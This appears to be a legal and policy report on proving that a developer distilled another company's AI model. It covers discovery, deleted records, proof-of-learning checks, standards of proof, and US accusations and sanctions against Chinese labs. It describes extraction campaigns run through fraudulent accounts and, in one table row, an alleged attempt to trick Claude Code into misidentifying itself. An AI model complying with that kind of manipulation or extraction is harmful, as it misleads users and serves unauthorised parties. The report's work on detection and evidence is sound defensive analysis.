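The draft's explanatory note is still a useful guide to what a sceptical judge might ask: whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators can get access to it. According to the note, a Rule 902(13) certificate proves authenticity but not reliability. A secret traffic classifier with no published error rate would do badly on most of these points, so Alder should use its classifier to find accounts and then prove the case with the underlying records.

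### What discovery could reach

Once a lawsuit is under way, each side can use discovery to demand information from the other that is relevant and proportionate to the case. Alder must first file a complaint plausible enough to survive a motion to dismiss. Its logs and a positive watermark test might well meet that standard.

| Brock's records | What Alder could learn |
|---|---|
| Training files and lists of datasets | Whether they contain Alder's answers, and which training runs used them |
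| Invoices and contracts for data | Who supplied the answers, and what the supplier told Brock |
| Checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) | What changed when Brock trained on the answers |
| Final weights | Whether the model on sale has memorised Alder's text |
| Staff messages | Who ordered the data, and what they knew |

A checkpoint saved just before Brock trained on Alder's answers would be an excellent reference model for a behavioural test. It would also help to prove the consequence of using the answers, because Brock could retrain from it without them. Suppose the model scored 61% on a maths benchmark before this training, 74% after it, and 70% when retrained without the answers. The answers would account for about 4 of the 13 points gained. Brock would object to the cost of retraining, which could be small for a short fine-tuning run but enormous for a large one.

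The AI copyright cases suggest how inspection might work. In the newspapers' case, the *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) for Microsoft restricted the company's training data to attorneys' eyes only and provided for inspection "in a secure room on a secured laptop". That setup suits a search for newspaper articles, but a laptop can't run a frontier model, so Alder's experts would need a secured server with enough graphics processors to test Brock's weights.

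The experts would also need somewhere safe to store their work. The New York Times told the court in November 2024 that OpenAI engineers had accidentally erased search results that the newspaper's experts had stored on a machine OpenAI provided. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original file names and folders.

Discovery can go well beyond training data. In March 2026 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Staff messages often include legal advice, which is privileged. Rule 502(d) of the US Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* lets a judge order that disclosing a privileged document doesn't waive the privilege, so lawyers can produce large collections of messages with less fear of including a privileged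 one by mistake.

Alder would have to disclose its own records too. In its lawsuit with the New York Times, OpenAI asked for the prompts and outputs behind an exhibit in which the Times showed ChatGPT reproducing its articles, and asked to question the consultant who worked on the exhibit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). Brock would ask about any tests that Alder ran but didn't publish.

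### When records have disappeared

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them, and the records can't be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge must find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records before telling jurors to presume that they were unfavourable or, in an extreme case, deciding the lawsuit against that party.

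The timing of the deletion matters a great deal. If Brock deletes training files every 60 days and the March files disappeared in May, before anyone had complained, Alder probably gets no remedy for the loss. If Brock's manager tells staff to wipe the "Alder folder" the day after receiving Alder's letter, the court may well allow a jury to presume that the folder contained Alder's answers. That presumption could fill a gap in the proof that Brock trained on the answers, but it would do little to show how much they improved Brock's model.

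The same rule applies to Alder. If Alder let its logs expire after deciding to sue, Brock could argue that the logs would have shown an innocent customer behind the 600 accounts.

### Records in China

A US court with jurisdiction over Brock can order it to produce any records it keeps in China. In a 1987 case involving the French aircraft maker Aérospatiale, the Supreme Court held that a foreign law against disclosure doesn't automatically prevent such an order. Judges weigh the importance of the records, the interests of both countries and whether the evidence is available elsewhere.

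Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, however, forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to a foreign court without official approval, and a separate law has a similar rule for personal information. China accepts requests for evidence through the Hague Evidence Convention, but it restricts the broad pre-trial requests that American lawyers rely on. Foreign lawyers also can't question engineers under oath in China on their own initiative.

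Brock may therefore face penalties in China for disclosing its records and in the US for withholding them. If it withholds them, a US judge can treat disputed facts as proved or enter a default judgment against it. Alder might then win without seeing the training files, but it would have trouble collecting the money if Brock had no assets outside China.

Alder should first look for copies elsewhere. A reseller, a cloud provider or a former employee in another country may have invoices, server records or messages. Alder could also sue in China, where a court can order a party to produce a document and, if the party refuses without good reason, accept the other side's account of what it says. But Chinese courts don't offer American-style discovery, so Alder would have to know enough to ask for a particular document.

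### How an accused developer could clear itself

Brock's best defence is a good record of its own training. If it hashed and timestamped every dataset when it trained the model, a neutral expert could search those files for Alder's answers and run an ordinary watermark detector on them. Alder could still object that Brock may have shown the expert the wrong files.

Proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, is meant to deal with that reply. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and checks whether the result is close to the saved version.

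The verifier can do this for a random selection of intervals. Suppose Brock divided its training into 10,000 intervals, used Alder's answers in 1% of them and falsified the records for those. A verifier who repeated 100 intervals would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of picking at least one with a false record. With 300 intervals, the chance would be 95%.

Deciding what counts as close is difficult because different processors round and add numbers slightly differently, so even an honest repetition rarely matches exactly. *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang et al., 2023) showed that cheats can exploit the necessary tolerance to pass off false records.

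Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), added a check based on memorisation. A model usually predicts text it has just trained on better than similar text it hasn't reached yet, so each checkpoint should do better on the data that the developer's records place just before it than on similar data they place later. The training-order test by Kuditipudi and colleagues could provide a related check on the finished model. It needs only a random sample of the training record, and it works within a single phase of training if the developer shuffled that phase's data.

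These memorisation checks are better at confirming that Brock used the data it listed than at finding data it left out. That is a serious limitation in a distillation case, because a useful set of answers can be a tiny fraction of a model's training data.

Cryptographers have also built proofs of training that keep the data secret. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported a system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps in sequence would take nearly three years, and frontier models are many thousands of times larger. Newer systems are presumably faster, but they would need to be enormously faster to prove a frontier training run.

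Repeating only part of the training is closer to practical. If a run cost $100 million, repeating 3% of it would cost about $3 million, which two large companies might accept in a major lawsuit. A fine-tuning run might be cheap enough to repeat in full. Brock would need to have saved the right checkpoints, data order and software, and the verifier would need similar hardware. This could show that one stage of training didn't use Alder's answers, but Alder could still argue that Brock had used them at an earlier stage.

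Even a complete record of the training data wouldn't show where the text originally came from. If a supplier used Cedar's model to rewrite Alder's answers before selling them to Brock, a search of the data for Alder's exact words would find nothing.

### The civil and criminal standards

In most US civil cases, the claimant must show that each element of its claim is more likely true than not. Many states require a higher standard for fraud, "clear and convincing" evidence. In a criminal case, the prosecutor must prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt, a standard that courts generally refuse to express as a number.

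Judging each element separately can give odd results. If Alder proved each of the five facts to a probability of 70%, and the facts were independent, the chance that all five were true would be only about 17% (0.7⁵), yet a jury that followed the usual instructions could still find for Alder. In practice the facts are connected, since proof that Brock ordered the answers also makes it more likely that Brock trained on them.

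Courts are also wary of probabilities that nobody has measured. In *People v. Collins* (1968), a prosecutor multiplied invented frequencies for details such as a blond ponytail and a yellow car, and suggested there was a one in 12 million chance that another couple would match. California's Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the prosecutor had no evidence for the individual frequencies or that the details were independent of one another. Alder's guess that only 2% of innocent companies would leave a project name in its logs has the same weakness. An expert could present the measured error rates of a watermark test but should leave such guesses out of the calculation.

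Under the civil standard, consequence is usually the hardest of the five facts to prove. Good logs can prove collection, and a reseller's records or Brock's training files may well be enough to prove attribution and use. Even with those files, Alder would have to show how much worse Brock's model would have been without the answers, and then how many customers Alder lost because of that difference. Alder could still win a contract claim with weak evidence of consequence, but might receive only nominal damages.

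In a criminal case, knowledge is likely to be harder to prove. A prosecutor might not have to prove lost sales, but would have to prove what a particular defendant knew and intended, which a watermark can't show. If a reseller created the false accounts and an engineer believed the company had bought the data legitimately, that could easily leave a reasonable doubt about the engineer's guilt, even if nobody disputed that Brock's model had learned from Alder's answers.

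## Accusations by governments and the standard of proof for sanctions

A government can punish Brock without proving anything in court. The United States keeps several lists of restricted foreign companies, and officials can add a company to some of them on much less evidence than a jury would need. American officials accused Chinese developers of distillation in increasing detail during 2026, but as of early December they don't seem to have put any company on a list for it.

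### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum (NSTM-4). He accused foreign entities, most of them in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. The memorandum named no company (Defense One, 2026). Kratsios wrote that the government "has information indicating" the campaigns. That information could be the government's own intelligence or the reports that AI companies had published in February.

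The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had already accused. It also sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security.

NSTM-4 promised to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practices with them and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. It imposed no penalty, and Lawfare doubted that it would frighten Chinese laboratories. The much heavier traffic that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in July supports that view.

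In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, as Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. That same week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese model developers with sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

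### What the September advisory alleges

In a joint advisory published on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models since at least late 2024.

| Company | When | American models | Alleged purpose or conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Training R1 and V3, including on reasoning, legal work and writing |
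| Moonshot | Since mid-2025 | 18 entries from the same four families | Training Kimi K2 on GPT-4o data and Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5 data |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Improving Qwen at software engineering, customer service and image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Improving its M2 model, and trying to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product |
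| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude and five GPT models | Improving Step 4 at coding and acting as an agent |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Extracting billions of tokens |

Several of these entries allege that a company trained on a model's outputs as well as collecting them, and a provider can seldom establish training from its logs. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, so it could have seen internal messages or training records that no provider has. The agencies may instead be repeating conclusions the providers gave them. The company-by-company list doesn't show which is the case, and it includes no account records, sample prompts or test results.

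The agencies seem to have had some source besides Anthropic's September report. They accuse StepFun, which isn't among the seven companies in that report, and leave out two that are, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Their account of Alibaba concerns late 2025, several months before the campaign Anthropic described, so it doesn't corroborate Anthropic's count of 151 million exchanges.

Some details in the advisory look careless. It dates DeepSeek's collection to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of models includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, before any of the listed Claude models existed. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but that wouldn't explain how a campaign that ended in mid-2025 used GPT-5.

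Moonshot's list has similar problems. It counts Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Nano Banana separately, although they are two names for the same model. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published under a licence that lets anyone use it, so distilling that model was not necessarily unauthorised. These errors don't show that the main accusations are false, but Brock's lawyers would start with errors like these, and readers who can't see the underlying evidence have little else to judge the accusations by.

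The advisory's broadest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is weak because the amount of text a company collects doesn't show how much its model improved by training on it. The agencies also say the companies saved a lot of time and money, but don't estimate how much.

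They also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. The figure is narrow, but DeepSeek's V3 report had already said that it covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data.

### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The agencies say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". US intelligence analysts are supposed to use "likely" for a probability of 55% to 80%. If the agencies followed that convention, they thought there was a 20% to 45% chance that the Chinese government didn't know.

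A government can also be aware of a distillation campaign without ordering or helping it. It might have learned of the campaign from the news, or know only that its companies distil foreign models in general. The Next Web was right to point out that the phrase isn't an allegation that the government directed the campaign.

The difference matters most for a criminal charge of economic espionage, where prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government. Evidence that officials in Beijing had heard about the queries wouldn't prove this. Restricting a company's imports doesn't require establishing any link between the company and its government.

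### The recommended defences

The agencies recommend that American providers detect suspicious activity, alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with one another and with cloud platforms.

To detect distillation, they suggest comparing what a customer pays for with how much it uses. They say Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which would make a single account look unusually busy. New accounts that immediately use their full allowance are another warning sign. These checks could catch a campaign whose prompts look ordinary, but they would probably also flag small businesses that share a login to save money.

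The second recommendation, subtly altering answers, could be unfair to innocent customers. It may also fail against the most capable distillers, companies that the agencies say have "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" for detecting countermeasures. The agencies also say that some of these companies' systems switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one.

Because the AI companies compete with one another, American antitrust law makes their lawyers nervous about sharing intelligence. Just Security argues that narrow sharing about attacks would probably be lawful, but that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission should say so, as they did for cybersecurity information in 2014.

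Some defences don't require identifying a distiller. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic introduced a feature that stops users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning.

### What an agency must show

The most discussed penalty is the Entity List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains. Exporters need a licence to send a listed company controlled goods or technology, such as advanced chips. To add a company, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has taken part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

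In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the US Supreme Court used the phrase "specific and articulable facts" to describe what a police officer needs before stopping and frisking someone. The standard rules out a bare hunch, so officials couldn't properly list Brock just because its model had improved suspiciously fast. A payment record connecting Brock to the 600 accounts would probably be enough.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) adopted this test, it specified that the test could cover conduct involving items outside its export rules. Sending prompts to an American model could therefore count if officials considered it a threat to national security or foreign policy.

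| | Civil lawsuit | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A judge or jury | A committee of officials, by majority vote |
| How sure they must be | Each element is more likely than not | Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts |
| Proof that Brock trained on the answers | Needed for some claims | Not required if collection is enough of a threat |
| Proof of harm | Usually needed for damages | A significant risk of harmful activity is enough |
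| Access to the evidence | Brock can demand it in discovery | Brock may never see it |
| Reversal | Appeal to a higher court | Usually a unanimous vote of the same committee |

The committee consists of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury. Its voting rules, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, make it easier to add a company than to remove one, so a single department could keep Brock on the list even if the evidence against it were discredited.

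Evidence too weak to win a lawsuit could therefore support a listing. In the earlier example, once Alder allowed for public datasets, a positive watermark test left only a 31% chance that Brock had obtained Alder's answers without permission. That wouldn't satisfy a civil jury, but officials could cite the result along with account records to show reasonable cause.

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, sets a more demanding test for a second kind of penalty. It authorises sanctions on foreign companies that have "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft of trade secrets", if the theft also poses a significant threat to US security, foreign policy or the US economy. Alder's answers may not be secrets, and LawAI considers a successful trade-secret claim over distillation very unlikely under current law. LawAI also warns that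 the concept of theft would have no limit if it covered every breach of a provider's terms. It sees false identities and evasion of access controls as the more serious legal issue.

### Secret evidence and the courts

Officials seldom publish detailed reasons for these listings. Just Security describes the underlying records as undisclosed, often classified and "legally durable". The records are durable partly because courts have little power to examine them.

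Congress exempted Entity List decisions from the ordinary law that lets companies challenge federal agencies. A listed company can ask the committee to remove it, or argue in court that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers, but it can't sue solely because the evidence was weak. Changji Esquel, a Xinjiang textile company listed over alleged forced labour, argued that officials had exceeded their powers, but in 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend its listing.

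Ordinary judicial review can determine whether restrictions stand. In 2021 the Pentagon put Xiaomi on a separate list of Chinese military companies, a decision that courts could review. The Pentagon's evidence included Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI, and an award that a Chinese ministry had given its founder. A federal judge found this evidence inadequate and blocked the restrictions, and the Pentagon removed Xiaomi from the list two months later.

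The president can also freeze a company's American property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Courts can review those decisions, but they defer heavily to the government, which may show the judge classified evidence that the company doesn't get to see. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), which concerned a different national-security law, an appeals court held that a Chinese-owned business was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence. Ralls owned wind farms in Oregon, however, and a Chinese developer with no property or presence in the United States may not have that right.

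Secrecy is sometimes justified, because publishing an intercepted message could reveal how the NSA got it. But when the evidence is secret, a listing wouldn't give outsiders much more reason to believe the accusation. Alder also couldn't prove its own case in court just by pointing to the listing.

### Sanctions and bills by December 2026

Concern about relations with China, as well as the evidence, has held officials back. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that by June a panel of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou found that by mid-October officials had still not listed any Chinese developer of open models over distillation. A month later, Hansen (2026) was still urging them to do so in *The Case for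 Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

On 24 November the Commerce Department added a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba to its export blacklist. The department cited concern about the diversion of AI chips to China, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), so the listing was not a finding that Alibaba had distilled Claude. A Commerce rule reported earlier that month also restricted chip sales, in this case to certain data centres abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

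The closest precedent came in October, when the State Department used the "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" test to sanction five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. By then, a judge had dismissed the economic espionage charges against Ding and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026). The test fits Ding's case, which concerned stolen company secrets, far better than it fits distillation from answers sold through an API.

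Congress has considered a bill specifically about distillation, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 in April, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, but Congress had not passed it by mid-November. If it became law, the executive branch would have 180 days to identify attackers and the networks that supply them with fraudulent accounts. The State Department would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", and Commerce would have 210 days from enactment to decide whether to add the listed companies to the Entity List. The president could also choose to freeze the attackers' property.

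The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, argues that existing laws are probably inadequate but that the bill needs changes to protect legitimate research. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, sets out the main criticisms. Critics say the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which companies can rewrite at any time, and should instead require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also say the public list could be based on AI companies' claims to the government, without independent checks, so they want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation.

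That last change seems especially worthwhile. According to PolicyRisk, the State Department couldn't publish confidential information from a model's owner without the owner's permission, so without a required summary, Alder could help put Brock on a public list and keep its reasons private.

A second, bipartisan bill would have NIST, the government's standards institute, develop guidance on countering distillation attacks, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. Good guidance could help prove distillation as well as defend against it, for instance by setting out how to test a model and report the test's error rates.

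### China's replies

The Chinese government has denied the accusations from the start. Its embassy in Washington called NSTM-4 "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Reuters reported in November, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in Chengdu in July. One American official told Reuters that the US government saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

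After Bessent's threat, China's Commerce Ministry responded that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). This is quite plausible, since many leading Chinese models are open. But a fair comparison of the two countries' accusations depends on whether the developer permitted distillation, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 does permit it.

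The ministry gave its fullest reply on 9 September, the day after the advisory. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, and described the advisory as evidence of "technological hegemony", an attempt to monopolise computing power and suppress competition. The spokesperson said that distillation was a neutral technique that developers worldwide, including American ones, used to learn from one another's models. The spokesperson also said that calling it an attack showed American anxiety and a double standard, and that China would take "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) added in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory had provided no evidence.

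Judging by the public record, the complaint about evidence is fair. The objection about legal basis also has some merit, because no American law forbids distillation itself. But defending distillation doesn't address the allegations about false accounts.

In October the ministry objected to the sanctions in the Ding case and to an American order that federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI. It accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security, and asked it to lift the restrictions and use the two countries' dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

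The accused companies have mostly let their government argue their case. None of the six responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. Alibaba has publicly disputed at least one other American accusation, rejecting the Pentagon's description of it as a Chinese military company in June (Liu, 2026, *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*). But its silence about distillation is poor evidence of guilt, because even an innocent company has good reason to say nothing if it expects sanctions or a lawsuit.
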